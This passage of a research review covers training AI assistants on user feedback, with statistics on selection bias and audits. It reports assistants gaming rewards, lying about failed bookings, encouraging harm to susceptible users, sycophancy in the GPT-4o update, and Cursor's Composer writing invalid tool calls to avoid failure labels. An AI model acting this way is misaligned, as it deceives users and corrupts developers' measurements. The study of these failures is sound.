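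The retrained assistant then recommended sets from some of the same brands and promised delivery within 30 minutes. The judge marked the complaint as resolved. If these were the same products, the assistant had learned to claim that it met the customer's condition without meeting it.

### One piece of feedback per task

*Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that works with files and software tools. The agent got one attempt at each task and one response from the user, then moved on. A larger language model, Gemma 4 31B, simulated the users by comparing the finished work with a hidden list of criteria and returning a score and a comment.

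With only one attempt, the agent may learn that its approach was poor without discovering a better one. The researchers therefore had it make seven more attempts after each task, using copies of the original files. A frozen copy of the starting model turned the user's feedback into a checklist and scored the attempts. Training favoured those that scored above the group's average.

The agent, based on the small model Gemma 4 E4B, worked through 1,800 tasks drawn from AI research papers and their code. The table shows its average score, out of 100, on 200 new tasks.

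| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 21.3 |
| Hindsight distillation on the seven practice attempts | 26.1 |
| Reinforcement learning on the single real attempt | 37.0 |
| Practice, with a checklist based only on the task | 37.4 |
| Practice, with a checklist based on the task and the feedback | 41.2 |

A second run with the tasks in a different order scored 40.7. On a separate set of office tasks, practice with feedback raised the score from 40.2 to 46.8. Hindsight distillation did much worse than scoring whole attempts, perhaps because one comment on a finished report gives little guidance about the many individual steps that led to it. On research tasks, practice with a checklist based only on the task produced most of the 20-point gain, and the user's feedback accounted for only about 4 points.

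The researchers also tested imperfect feedback in shorter runs of 320 tasks. The agent scored 28.2 without user feedback, 29.1 when the feedback included scores but no comments, and 29.0 when comments were misleading on 80% of tasks. It also scored substantially higher than the untrained model when feedback was missing for a random half of the tasks.

These results are only weak evidence that the method is robust, because the tests were mild. The misleading comments came with accurate scores, and whether feedback was missing didn't depend on how satisfied the user was, so there was no selection bias. The differences between 28.2, 29.0 and 29.1 are too small to show that imperfect feedback helped. In a separate check on 100 tasks, the rank correlation between the checklist's scores for the practice attempts and the true scores was 0.82 with honest feedback, 0.68 with no feedback and 0.67 with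 corrupted feedback. Corrupted feedback therefore gave no benefit but did little harm compared with no feedback, probably because the checklist also drew on the task itself.

### Does the model also learn users' mistakes?

The main objection to learning from corrections is that users are sometimes wrong. Hindsight distillation resists false corrections only as well as the model does when it reads them. Suppose that a chatbot correctly names Canberra as the capital of Australia, and the user insists that it is Sydney. If the model's probability of writing "Canberra" falls from 98% to 70% after it reads the user's reply, the signal for that word is log(0.70/0.98), or about −0.34. Training then makes the correct answer less likely for everyone who asks. If the reply doesn't change the model's probabilities, the signal is zero and training does no harm.

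Experiments by Kim and Khashabi (2025), cited in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), give reason to doubt that resistance. An objection swayed models more when it came as a follow-up in conversation than when they evaluated both positions at once. Casual objections were more persuasive than formal critiques, and detailed reasoning was persuasive even when its conclusion was wrong. Chat logs contain many casual follow-ups, but hindsight distillation presents the reply as guidance that the model reads before it scores the answer, so the size of the effect may differ.

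Even accurate feedback can teach a model to agree too readily. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) uses training examples in which users propose correct answers to arithmetic problems and the model confirms them. A model trained on these examples also confirms wrong answers, because always agreeing with the user produces the same responses in the examples as checking the arithmetic.

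Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't by itself distinguish well-meant feedback from attempts to manipulate the model. They suggest adding principles to the prompt that presents the user's reply, but don't test this. Training barely changed Qwen3-8B's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions (36.6% before, 36.5% after). This is mildly reassuring, but the test doesn't include users pushing for a false answer. SLIFT offers some protection, because a false correction isn't a requirement that every valid answer must meet. But the same model determines what counts as valid, so the protection is weakest on subjects where the model is uncertain about the facts.

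Two other papers propose remedies that developers could adapt. *Pigeonholing* (2026) addresses models that get trapped by earlier mistakes in a conversation, whether the user's or their own. It proposes inserting artificial errors into conversations about problems with checkable answers and rewarding the model for answering correctly anyway. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows mathematically how flawed human feedback can lead training to favour agreement over accuracy. It proposes choosing, from the models that agree with users' errors no more than the original model did, the one closest to what ordinary training would produce. Measuring that agreement requires questions with known answers, which are much easier to find for capital cities than for advice on a difficult letter.

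## How can developers collect labels that represent all users?

Hindsight distillation and ratings cover only the users who choose to reply or rate. Developers can instead select responses at random and find out whether each one was satisfactory.

### Judging a random sample

In a random audit, the developer randomly samples responses from the log and has people judge them, whether or not the users left a rating. In the running example, an assistant gives 10,000 responses and 8,000 of them satisfy the user. If annotators correctly judge a random sample of 400 responses, they will find about 320 satisfactory. The standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 400), or 2 percentage points, so the estimate will usually fall between 76% and 84%. The estimate from the 200 voluntary ratings was 40%.

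The audit also makes the voluntary ratings more useful, because it lets the developer estimate κ. From the ratings alone, the developer could tell only that the odds of a satisfactory response were two thirds of κ. An audit result of 80% implies a κ of 6, and the range from 76% to 84% implies a κ between about 5 and 8. The developer can then correct for the shift that selective ratings caused by adding log κ to the log-odds from a satisfaction classifier trained on those ratings. If κ varies by topic, each topic needs its own audit. With 200 judgements per topic, the standard error would be about 3.5 points for code that satisfies 60% of users and 2.1 points for letters that satisfy 90%, so the developer could easily tell which did better.

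### Correcting a model's labels

People can judge only a few hundred responses at reasonable cost, whereas a classifier or an LLM judge can label the whole log but makes mistakes. Prediction-powered inference uses the audit to measure those mistakes and correct for them. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, estimate an average as

estimated q = (1/N) · Σ f(X_i) + (1/n) · Σ (Y_j − f(X_j))

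Here f(X) is the model's label. The first sum covers all N responses in the log, and the second covers the n responses in the audit. The estimate is the model's average label plus the average difference between the human and model labels. Survey statisticians have long used this formula, which they call the difference estimator. It is also a doubly robust estimator whose propensities are known because the developer set them.

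Suppose 80% of the responses in a log are satisfactory, and a classifier correctly labels 60% of the satisfactory responses and 60% of the unsatisfactory ones. It labels 56% of the log satisfactory. In a typical audit of 400 responses, annotators label 320 (80%) satisfactory and the classifier labels 224 (56%) satisfactory, a difference of 24 percentage points. Adding that difference to the classifier's estimate for the full log gives the correct 80%. The correction works however biased the classifier is, but a poor classifier can make the estimate less precise.

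| Classifier's accuracy | Share it calls good | Average correction | Standard error | Tuned weight | Standard error with tuned weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No classifier | – | – | 2.0 | – | – |
| 60% | 56% | +24 | 2.9 | 0.13 | 2.0 |
| 75% | 65% | +15 | 2.4 | 0.35 | 1.8 |
| 95% | 77% | +3 | 1.1 | 0.81 | 1.0 |

The classifier that is right 60% of the time raises the standard error from 2.0 to 2.9 points because its errors vary more from one response to the next than satisfaction does. In this example, a classifier must be right about 83% of the time to improve on the audit alone.

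Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, avoid the loss by giving the model's labels a weight, λ:

estimated q = audit average + λ · (model's average over the log − model's average in the audit)

If the classifier calls more responses good in the audit than in the whole log, the audit probably contains too many good responses by chance, so the formula lowers the estimate by an amount that depends on λ. A λ of 0 ignores the classifier, and a λ of 1 gives the original formula. When the log is much larger than the audit, the best λ is the covariance between human and model labels divided by the variance of the model's labels, and the developer can estimate it from the audit. With the best λ, even the 60% classifier doesn't make the estimate worse, though it barely improves it. This guarantee holds for large samples, but a very small audit may give a poor estimate of λ.

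The benefit depends on how closely the human and automatic labels agree. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) applies the method to comparisons between translation systems. It shows that the share of human judgements saved is roughly the squared correlation between human and automatic scores, measured on the differences between two systems. For a single average, the correlation is measured on the labels themselves. The squared correlation is 0.73 for the 95% classifier, so about 110 human judgements combined with the automatic labels would be as precise as 400 human judgements alone. For the 60% classifier it is 0.03, which saves about ten judgements. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) likewise finds that a corrected judge is more precise than human labels alone only for some combinations of the judge's accuracy and the true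 share of good responses.

A developer also has to divide its budget between human and automatic labels. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) recommends buying more trusted labels when the uncertainty they leave accounts for a larger share of the total variance than the labels do of the total cost. In its experiment, trusted labels for 5% of the data gave a ranking accuracy of 94% at a fourteenth of the cost of labelling everything, though by this rule 5% was too few for the best precision. A developer who has already scored every response in the log can improve precision only with a larger audit or a better model.

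The developer needs to audit responses that the classifier was not trained on. A classifier usually makes fewer errors on its training examples, so an audit of those examples would underestimate its errors on the rest of the log, and the correction would be too small.

### When annotators don't know what the user wanted

An audit can give the wrong satisfaction rate if annotators misjudge responses. Suppose they recognise all 8,000 satisfactory responses but also approve half of the 2,000 that failed, perhaps because they can't see that a formula gave an error in the user's spreadsheet. The audit will then estimate satisfaction at 90% instead of 80%. Auditing more responses would make the developer more confident in the wrong figure, and prediction-powered inference would adjust the classifier's estimate to match it.

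Whether labels need to come from users depends on what the developer wants to measure. Annotators with time and access to sources may be better than users at recognising false statements, but to measure satisfaction, the developer needs feedback from the users themselves.

### Asking users at random

An assistant can choose a response at random and ask the user whether it helped, but the user may not answer. Suppose it asks about 400 responses, and 70% of satisfied users answer but only 40% of dissatisfied ones do. If it receives 224 yeses and 32 noes, satisfaction appears to be 88% when it is actually 80%. This is still selection bias, though milder than in the voluntary ratings. Without knowing anything about the 144 users who didn't answer, developers can conclude that satisfaction among those asked is between 56% and 92%. With the voluntary ratings, the range was 0.8% to 98.8%.

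Amazon has tested whether asking for feedback annoys users. In *When a Voice Assistant Asks for Feedback*, Deng and Murari (2021) randomly divided 50,000 users of a voice assistant into two groups. The assistant sometimes asked one group questions such as "Did that answer your question?" and never asked the other. Over three, six and eight weeks, the groups differed by no more than 0.4% in how often they used the assistant, how likely they were to return the next day and how many unprompted complaints they made. This is good evidence that occasional questions do little harm, but the assistant asked after fewer than 1% of interactions, so the test provides little evidence about frequent questions.

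In a separate analysis of ordinary usage data, the share of questions that customers answered peaked at three questions a week for the least active customers and four for the moderately active. For the most active, it had not peaked by five. The number of questions can therefore affect who answers as well as how many people do. If a developer asks everyone five times a week, active users may be overrepresented among the answers. Weighting by activity can correct for this, but not for differences between satisfied and dissatisfied users who are equally active.

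Deng and Murari also compared 23 combinations of request and question type. Combinations that more people answered drew more positive replies (a correlation of 0.44). Satisfied people may be more likely to answer, but some of the correlation probably comes from how the researchers defined the two measures. The analysis scored the tone of whatever people said after the question, including "shut up", which counted as no answer.

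### What should the assistant ask for?

Users can answer yes or no with little effort, but a correction tells the developer what the assistant should have said. *Learning New Skills after Deployment* (Xu, Ung and colleagues, 2022) compared the two using now-obsolete chatbots that searched the internet. Crowdworkers chose a task, such as finding a small dog breed for someone with allergies, and judged every response. If a response was bad, they explained why in their own words. They also identified the cause and corrected it by writing a better search query, selecting the relevant search result or writing a better answer.

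The researchers trained two chatbots on different parts of this feedback. The table shows the share of responses that people then judged good.

| Feedback used in training | BlenderBot 2 | SeeKeR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2% | 49.3% |
| Written explanations | 37.0% | 51.3% |
| Good or bad | 37.8% | 55.5% |
| Better answers | 40.3% | 52.2% |
| Corrections to the step that failed | 42.0% | 56.7% |
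| Corrections to the step that failed, and good or bad | 47.0% | 59.1% |

Good-or-bad labels did better than rewritten answers for SeeKeR but worse for BlenderBot 2. The training methods also differed, so the table doesn't isolate the value of each kind of feedback. The good-or-bad labels in the table trained DIRECTOR, the method JUICER used to avoid the wording of bad replies. When the researchers used the same labels to pick the best of several candidate responses, the scores were 36.1% and 53.7%.

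The crowdworkers were paid to give every kind of feedback on every response, but Xu and colleagues warn that detailed requests could put off real users. They suggest that lighter or more conversational requests might work better in a public product. Corrections that improve training by a few more points may be a poor choice if only a tenth as many people provide them, especially if those people have unusual needs.

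Better tools can make detailed feedback easier to give. Sharma and colleagues built FeedbackGPT, a version of ChatGPT's interface in which users could highlight a passage and comment on it, or open a separate panel where the model asked questions to clarify a vague complaint. Twenty people did one writing task with ChatGPT and another with FeedbackGPT, and they gave more and better feedback with FeedbackGPT. But the researchers had recruited every participant and set tasks that required feedback, so the study doesn't show whether such tools would lead users who normally give no feedback to start giving it.

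### Asking when something seems wrong

To avoid bothering satisfied users, an assistant can ask for feedback only when it detects a problem. *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (Hancock, Bordes and colleagues, 2019) describes an early chatbot that did this. After each user message, a classifier estimated the probability that the user was satisfied with the conversation. If it was below 50%, the chatbot said, "Oops! Sorry. What should I have said instead?" and the answer became a training example. When the user seemed satisfied, the chatbot learned to imitate the user's messages, which made sense because both sides were making small talk.

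The researchers tested how often the chatbot picked the right reply from 20 candidates. When it was trained on 20,000 examples of human conversation, adding 60,000 answers to its question raised accuracy from 30.3% to 37.8%, and also adding 60,000 imitated messages raised it to 39.7%. With the full 131,000 human examples, adding both kinds of data raised accuracy only from 44.7% to 46.3%. On average, 20,000 answers helped about as much as 60,000 imitated messages, probably because each answer dealt with a mistake. Accuracy fell from 30.3% to 22.7% when the researchers trained the chatbot on its own replies for which the classifier predicted satisfaction.

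Hancock and colleagues tested two ways for a chatbot to decide when to ask users for feedback. A classifier trained on just 1,000 ratings found 84% of the dissatisfied users in a test, and 84% of the users it flagged were dissatisfied. Asking whenever the chatbot was unsure what to say worked much less well. To be right even half the time, that method could flag only 4% of the dissatisfied users. Small talk allows many good replies, so a chatbot can be unsure which to choose even when its reply is good. The test was somewhat easier than real use because it left out replies rated 2 out of 5 and crowdworkers played the users.

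Targeted questions work well for collecting corrections, but their answers are a poor measure of overall satisfaction. If a chatbot asks for feedback only when it predicts disapproval, most of the answers come from unhappy users, and developers get no feedback on failures it didn't detect. Asking only when a model's confidence is low causes the same kind of selection bias.

### Recording the chance of being asked

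The developer can correct for this selection by also asking about some of the other responses and recording the probability of asking about each one. Suppose a classifier is unsure about 2,000 of 10,000 responses and confident about the other 8,000. Users were satisfied with 40% of the first group and 90% of the second. The assistant asks about 200 randomly chosen responses from each group, and every user answers.

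| Classifier | Responses | Asked about | Chance of being asked | Satisfied answers | Each counts as | Estimated satisfied users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | 2,000 | 200 | 10% | 80 | 10 | 800 |
| Confident | 8,000 | 200 | 2.5% | 180 | 40 | 7,200 |

Asking only about the unsure group would give a satisfaction rate of 40%, and averaging all 400 answers would give 65%. Inverse propensity weighting gives the correct count of 8,000 satisfied users. The developer knows the probabilities here because it chose them.

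The sample gives developers 140 failures to learn from, compared with about 80 in a simple random sample of the same size. However, it measures the average less precisely, with a standard error of 1.8 points, whereas asking about 4% of each group and weighting the groups by size would give 1.7.

When the model's uncertainty predicts its errors well, targeting can also make the average more precise. *Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) combines the weights with the model's predictions. It sets each response's probability of selection in proportion to the model's uncertainty, so a response with a predicted 60% chance of being good is eight times as likely to be selected as one with a 95% chance. The estimate uses the model's prediction for every response and adds the weighted error for each response a person has labelled. In tests on opinion polls, census data and proteins,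 the method sometimes needed less than a fifth as many labels as a conventional sample.

The estimate can be unreliable when the model is confidently wrong. A response with a 0.1% chance of selection counts as 1,000 responses if selected, so one such response that the model got wrong moves the estimate for the whole log by 10 points. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) finds that poor uncertainty scores can make estimates very noisy for this reason, and proposes a sampling rule that is less sensitive to them. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026), which optimizes how to spend a labelling budget on comparisons between chatbots, requires every selection probability to stay above a chosen minimum. A minimum also keeps every probability above zero, as inverse propensity weighting requires.

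*Metric Match* (2026) uses scores from several LLM judges to choose texts for people to annotate, in order to measure how well one judge's scores match human scores. Because the texts are chosen for this purpose, their average rating may not represent all users.

Using the recorded probabilities to weight responses corrects for which users the assistant asks, but not for differences in who replies. If dissatisfied users are less likely to reply in both groups, the weighted estimate of satisfaction will still be too high.

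### How Amazon combined annotators and users

Developers can combine feedback from users, who know what they wanted but often don't answer, with labels from annotators, who can judge any response but may not know what the user wanted. Park, Yuan and colleagues used both to predict satisfaction with Alexa in *Large-scale Hybrid Approach for Predicting User Satisfaction with Conversational Agents* (2020). Alexa asked users "Did I answer your question?" after a random 0.01% of interactions of 43 kinds, which produced 1.3 million data points. Annotators labelled another 500,000 interactions of all kinds.

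The researchers trained one model on users' answers and another on annotators' labels. To judge an interaction, the system uses the user's own answer if there is one. If not, it uses the model trained on users' answers, provided that the interaction is of a suitable kind and the model's confidence is high. Otherwise it uses the model trained on annotators' labels.

To compare users with annotators, the researchers had annotators label 7,447 interactions in which Alexa had asked for feedback. About 64% of the users had answered yes or no, a far higher share than use thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons, and the annotators agreed with 97.4% of those answers. Agreement was high partly because nearly all users were satisfied. Cohen's kappa was 0.79, which implies that about 93% of the answers were positive if users and annotators gave positive ratings equally often. In that case, annotators missed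 about one in five of the interactions that users said had failed.

Among the rest, silence was the most common response, and annotators judged most of those interactions satisfactory. But Alexa never asked for feedback from people who interrupted it or told it to stop, and they were especially likely to be dissatisfied. Users' answers alone would therefore have overstated satisfaction with Alexa. For the final test, the researchers used annotators' labels for interruptions, silence and unsuitable requests, and users' answers for everything else. They included each type in proportion to its share of real traffic.

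| | Dissatisfying interactions found | Flagged interactions that were dissatisfying |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on annotators' labels | 46.6% | 77.2% |
| Combined system | 59.9% | 80.6% |

Almost all of the improvement came from the model trained on users' answers. With only one question per 10,000 interactions, the answers themselves covered too little of the traffic to make much difference. Part of the gain may come from how the test was labeled, because some of the correct labels were users' answers and only the combined system had learned from such answers. For users who interrupted or stayed silent, the test used annotators' guesses as labels, and nobody could check those guesses against what the users thought.

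## What happens when a deployed assistant is trained on this feedback?

In April 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT with a model trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI withdrew the model within days because it was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI trains its chatbots by reinforcement learning with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. For this update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, it added a signal based on users' ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment is that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably amplified the problem because users sometimes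 favour agreeable answers.

Modest changes to the signals' weights can tip training towards flattery. Suppose flattery lowers a response's score on the primary signal by 1 point and raises its score on the ratings signal by 3. If the ratings signal has weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, training favours flattery once 3w is greater than 1 − w, which happens when w passes 25%. OpenAI has not published the signal weights it used, so outsiders can't tell how much the ratings contributed.

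The warning signs before release were weak. Offline tests generally looked good, and so did an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, and it released the model because users seemed to like it.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Users in the A/B test preferred this version's responses and were more likely to come back daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that it was too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user, but OpenAI gave more weight to the test results.

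OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April, and complaints began at once. One user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", and the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the last couple of updates as too sycophantic, so the previous version had the problem too.

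The accounts differ in how firmly they attribute the problem to user ratings. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams traced it to putting too much weight on exchanges that users had liked. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, similarly attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI's later, fuller account treats the ratings as one likely contributor among several.

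OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to block releases over behaviour problems even when A/B test results look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some models early.

### Why the A/B test was a weak check

An A/B test assigns users to the old or new version at random, so a large enough difference in ratings must come from the versions. But randomisation doesn't make the ratings a better measure of satisfaction. As in month-to-month comparisons, approval can rise while satisfaction falls if κ also falls. A warmer version could lower κ by prompting more of the satisfied users to rate and making dissatisfied users less inclined to complain.

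A developer who has trained on ratings should expect this kind of error. Training favours whatever raises ratings, whether better help or more flattery, and an A/B test scored by ratings can't distinguish the two. Such a test can show that the training worked as intended on real users. Meta's live test did this for hearts, but the chatbot that received more hearts had also started saying needless goodbyes.

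OpenAI's A/B tests also tracked side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Both measures provide some protection against uneven response rates, but flattery can raise both measures too. Detecting the problem required a measure that flattery would not improve, such as whether the model corrected users' mistakes.

### Models that single out susceptible users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) had already shown in simulation how far such training could go. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small and now outdated model that its developer had trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and rated its responses. After each round of conversations, the researchers used KTO to train the model on the best-rated and worst-rated responses.

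The experiments covered four situations in which a harmful answer might please the user. In one, users asked for help with a booking, but the tool failed without their seeing it. Admitting the failure brought bad ratings, so the model learned to say that it had made the booking. In another, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rated it highly if it encouraged them. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

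The researchers then made most of the therapy users give sensible ratings. Only 2% still rewarded harmful encouragement, and their background descriptions suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The trained model gave these users harmful encouragement and gave the others appropriate advice. It also learned to do this when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

If the model had to treat all users alike, feedback from the 98% would have outweighed feedback from the 2%. Once it can tell the groups apart, it earns the highest reward by giving each group what that group rates highly. The result would look like an improvement in an A/B test. If approval among the 2% rose from 50% to 90% and nobody else's changed, overall approval would rise by 0.8 percentage points.

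Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards during training and two kinds of test afterwards.

| Safeguard or test | Result |
|---|---|
| Mixing in safety examples, up to 75% of the training data | Little reduction in harm, but better scores on safety tests |
| Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data | Often less harm, but sometimes subtler manipulation |
| Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity | Often little or no change after training, and none when 2% of therapy users were susceptible |
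| LLM judge reading the model's conversations | Caught open encouragement of harm, but could miss subtle steering |

With the filter in place, the booking model stopped lying about bookings and learned to talk users out of making them, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York. In the therapy conversations, the filter caught most of the openly harmful replies, but the model still became harmful by learning from the borderline ones that remained.

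These experiments show what training can produce, but not how often it would do so in a real product. Williams and colleagues concede that one of their four situations was unrealistic, and they didn't test real users. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that models were more sycophantic than users in conversations with people, but less sycophantic than users in simulated conversations. Simulated users may therefore reward agreement more than people do.

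Sparse feedback would also slow the learning. In a million real conversations, 20,000 might involve the susceptible 2%, and if 1% of those produced a rating, the developer would have 200 examples. That might be too few to learn from, but the largest chatbots have hundreds of millions of users and could collect many more.

### How real users rated conversations that could harm them

Real ratings also give cause for concern. Anthropic's study *Who's in Charge?* found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs, values or actions ("disempowerment potential"). The most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand of 1.5 million ordinary conversations.

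The approval figures come from a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated interactions. The pattern was consistent across subject areas, so it can't simply be that people rate more generously when they talk about relationships than when they ask for code.

This doesn't prove that users approved because of the harmful element. Each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more careful answer. The approval rate may also be high partly because people who disliked these intimate conversations were especially likely to leave without rating them. Still, if users had noticed the distortion and disliked it, a higher share of the ratings would probably have been thumbs-down.

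Ratings seem to have depended on whether users recognised the harm. They were high among users who had adopted a false belief, most of whom went on believing it. Users who regretted acting on Claude's guidance gave low ratings, though this is partly because the researchers detected regret from what users wrote in the rated conversation. The low ratings still suggest that a later rating can reflect harm that an immediate one misses.

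Experiments give better evidence of cause. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 people. Even one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict with another person. Participants still rated sycophantic responses as higher in quality and were more willing to use the chatbot again.

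Users may also fail to notice sycophancy. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), 24 people used two chatbots, one more sycophantic than the other, and only seven described a difference related to sycophancy. One participant gave the less sycophantic chatbot a low reliability score because it had rejected their mistaken theory. Training on that score would discourage a correct answer.

### What happens over successive rounds

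Training on ratings changes the assistant's responses, which can change who keeps using it and who rates it, and therefore the next set of labels. This can happen even if all users rate honestly and equally often. Suppose 6,000 users want reassurance and 4,000 want blunt advice. The developer follows the majority and makes the assistant more reassuring. In each round, 5% of the first group and 20% of the second stop using it. After one round, the share of users who want reassurance has risen from 60% to about 64%.

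| Rounds of training | Users who want reassurance | Users who want blunt advice | Share of ratings favouring reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6,000 | 4,000 | 60% |
| 1 | 5,700 | 3,200 | 64% |
| 2 | 5,415 | 2,560 | 68% |
| 3 | 5,144 | 2,048 | 72% |

No user has changed their mind, but the case for reassurance looks stronger after every round. A random audit of current conversations would not reveal the problem, because it would include only users who had stayed. To detect it, the developer would have to track all 10,000 original users, including the 2,808 who left.

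Something like this may be happening with Claude. In the rated conversations, disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, including within the subjects where it was already most common. *Who's in Charge?* suggests that new models may change who uses Claude, who gives feedback and how people behave, but it can't separate these effects from others, such as users becoming more comfortable disclosing personal problems.

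*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) simulated such a loop for up to a year. A very small model, Qwen3 0.6B, tried to buy 30 products a day in an artificial online shop. Each night, it trained on the attempts a judge had accepted as successful. When the judge had access to the true outcome, the average score on new tasks rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week, and a year-long run ended at 61. When the model judged its own work, its score reached 55 after one week but fell to 27 after two. Runs in which it was also given the user's comments averaged 5 after a year.

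Kongsilp then used a separate model, which didn't change during the runs, to judge success from the simulated user's reaction. One version wrongly counted polite remarks such as "thank you so much for trying" as approval. Three of its five runs collapsed after learning from one to three of these mislabeled failures on the first night. A stricter version counted only clear verdicts, and four of its five runs scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks. By day 60, those four had fallen to between 9 and 22, although at least 90% of their lessons were correct. They were learning from only about two examples a day, but Kongsilp doesn't know whether this caused the decline.

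Even accurately read feedback is unreliable if users can't see what happened. In a customer-service test, customers couldn't check whether the agent had made the right change in the company's database, and they often sincerely thanked the agent after it failed, so 80% of the conversations that the judge accepted were failures. After training on those accepted conversations, the larger of two models completed 4% of test tasks, down from 23%. Training on true outcomes also lowered its score, to 13%, probably because most of the successes came from one type of task. With three runs of each kind, chance could explain the gap between 4% and 13%.

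These tests used tiny models, and in the shop they mostly learned to complete a purchase instead of browsing until time ran out. A larger model might have more stable skills.

Repeated training can also have effects that nobody asked for in the feedback. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) used much the same method as hindsight distillation, with each trained model becoming the teacher for the next round. They took 20 harmful requests that Qwen3 14B answered safely or refused, and had a simulated user praise its responses. They told the simulated user to accept refusals and never press the model to comply. Yet compliance with a separate set of harmful requests rose from 31% to as much as 55%, and it reached 64% in a variant where the teacher wrote the training answers.

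In the same variant, replacing the user's praise with the single word "Excellent" raised compliance to 97%. Adding that word to a prompt had not increased the original model's compliance, so a one-off test would have missed the danger. However, the researchers reported each model at its most harmful stage of training, and randomly chosen harmless requests did not produce the effect. A developer training on ordinary conversations might therefore see a much weaker effect, or none.

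### How Cursor's model avoided bad scores

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani et al., 2026) describes how Cursor trains its coding assistant, Composer, on user feedback. The company turns users' reactions to the current model into rewards, trains on them and checks the result against a set of tests. It can release a new version about every five hours. In an A/B test, users kept 2.28% more of the assistant's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

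Composer also learned to exploit missing labels. It uses tools to read files and run commands, and Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call. The model learned to write invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, so those examples were discarded instead of counting against it.

Suppose a success earns +1, a failure earns −1 and a discarded example counts as 0. If the chance of success is p, an honest attempt earns 2p − 1 on average, which is below 0 whenever p is less than 50%. A broken call then scores better, because it is discarded. Training can encourage broken calls without ever rewarding them directly, because penalising failed attempts at hard tasks makes the alternatives relatively more likely. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures, which removes their advantage.

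Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it received no penalty for code that it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the model was making fewer and fewer edits, and changed the reward. Meta had the opposite problem with its chat characters, whose classifiers undervalued clarifying questions.

In both cases, the model's own behaviour determined which responses went unscored, so an estimate of the selection bias made before training would have become wrong as the model learned. This is a harder problem than the selection bias in an ordinary log, where users decide which responses go unrated and a developer can at least try to estimate their habits.

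Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a greater risk in live training but also more likely to be caught, because real users who need working code will object. They add that the reward must truly capture what users want. Programmers can often see that an edit is missing or broken, but someone who enjoys flattery may not complain about it. Cursor also reports reward hacking by a later model on artificial tasks scored by automated tests, so the problem is not confined to user feedback.

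### When users found what the tests missed

User complaints can help developers find faults even if ratings are risky to use as a reward. In August 2025, some Claude users began reporting worse answers. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the early reports were hard to distinguish from normal variation, but as they increased, the company investigated and found three infrastructure bugs. Willison's post *Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues* quotes the company's explanation that its evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, so the reports gave the company evidence it couldn't easily get otherwise.

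A similar case followed in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about its coding assistant and related products to three separate changes. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) explains that each change affected different users at different times, so people reported very different symptoms. The underlying model had not changed, and testing it alone would have found nothing wrong.

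In these cases, Anthropic used feedback to detect faults, which doesn't require a representative sample. If dissatisfied users are six times as likely to respond, faults come to light sooner. Engineers then look for the cause before changing anything, so a mistaken complaint takes some of their time but doesn't alter the model. In the GPT-4o episode, training on ratings probably helped to make the model sycophantic, but complaints from users helped OpenAI to recognise the fault within three days.

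### Balancing rewards and waiting for results

Developers can also limit the harm by combining ratings with other rewards. Meta's model lost much less helpfulness when hearts had a weight of 0.1 instead of 0.3, and OpenAI says its primary reward had restrained sycophancy before the update.

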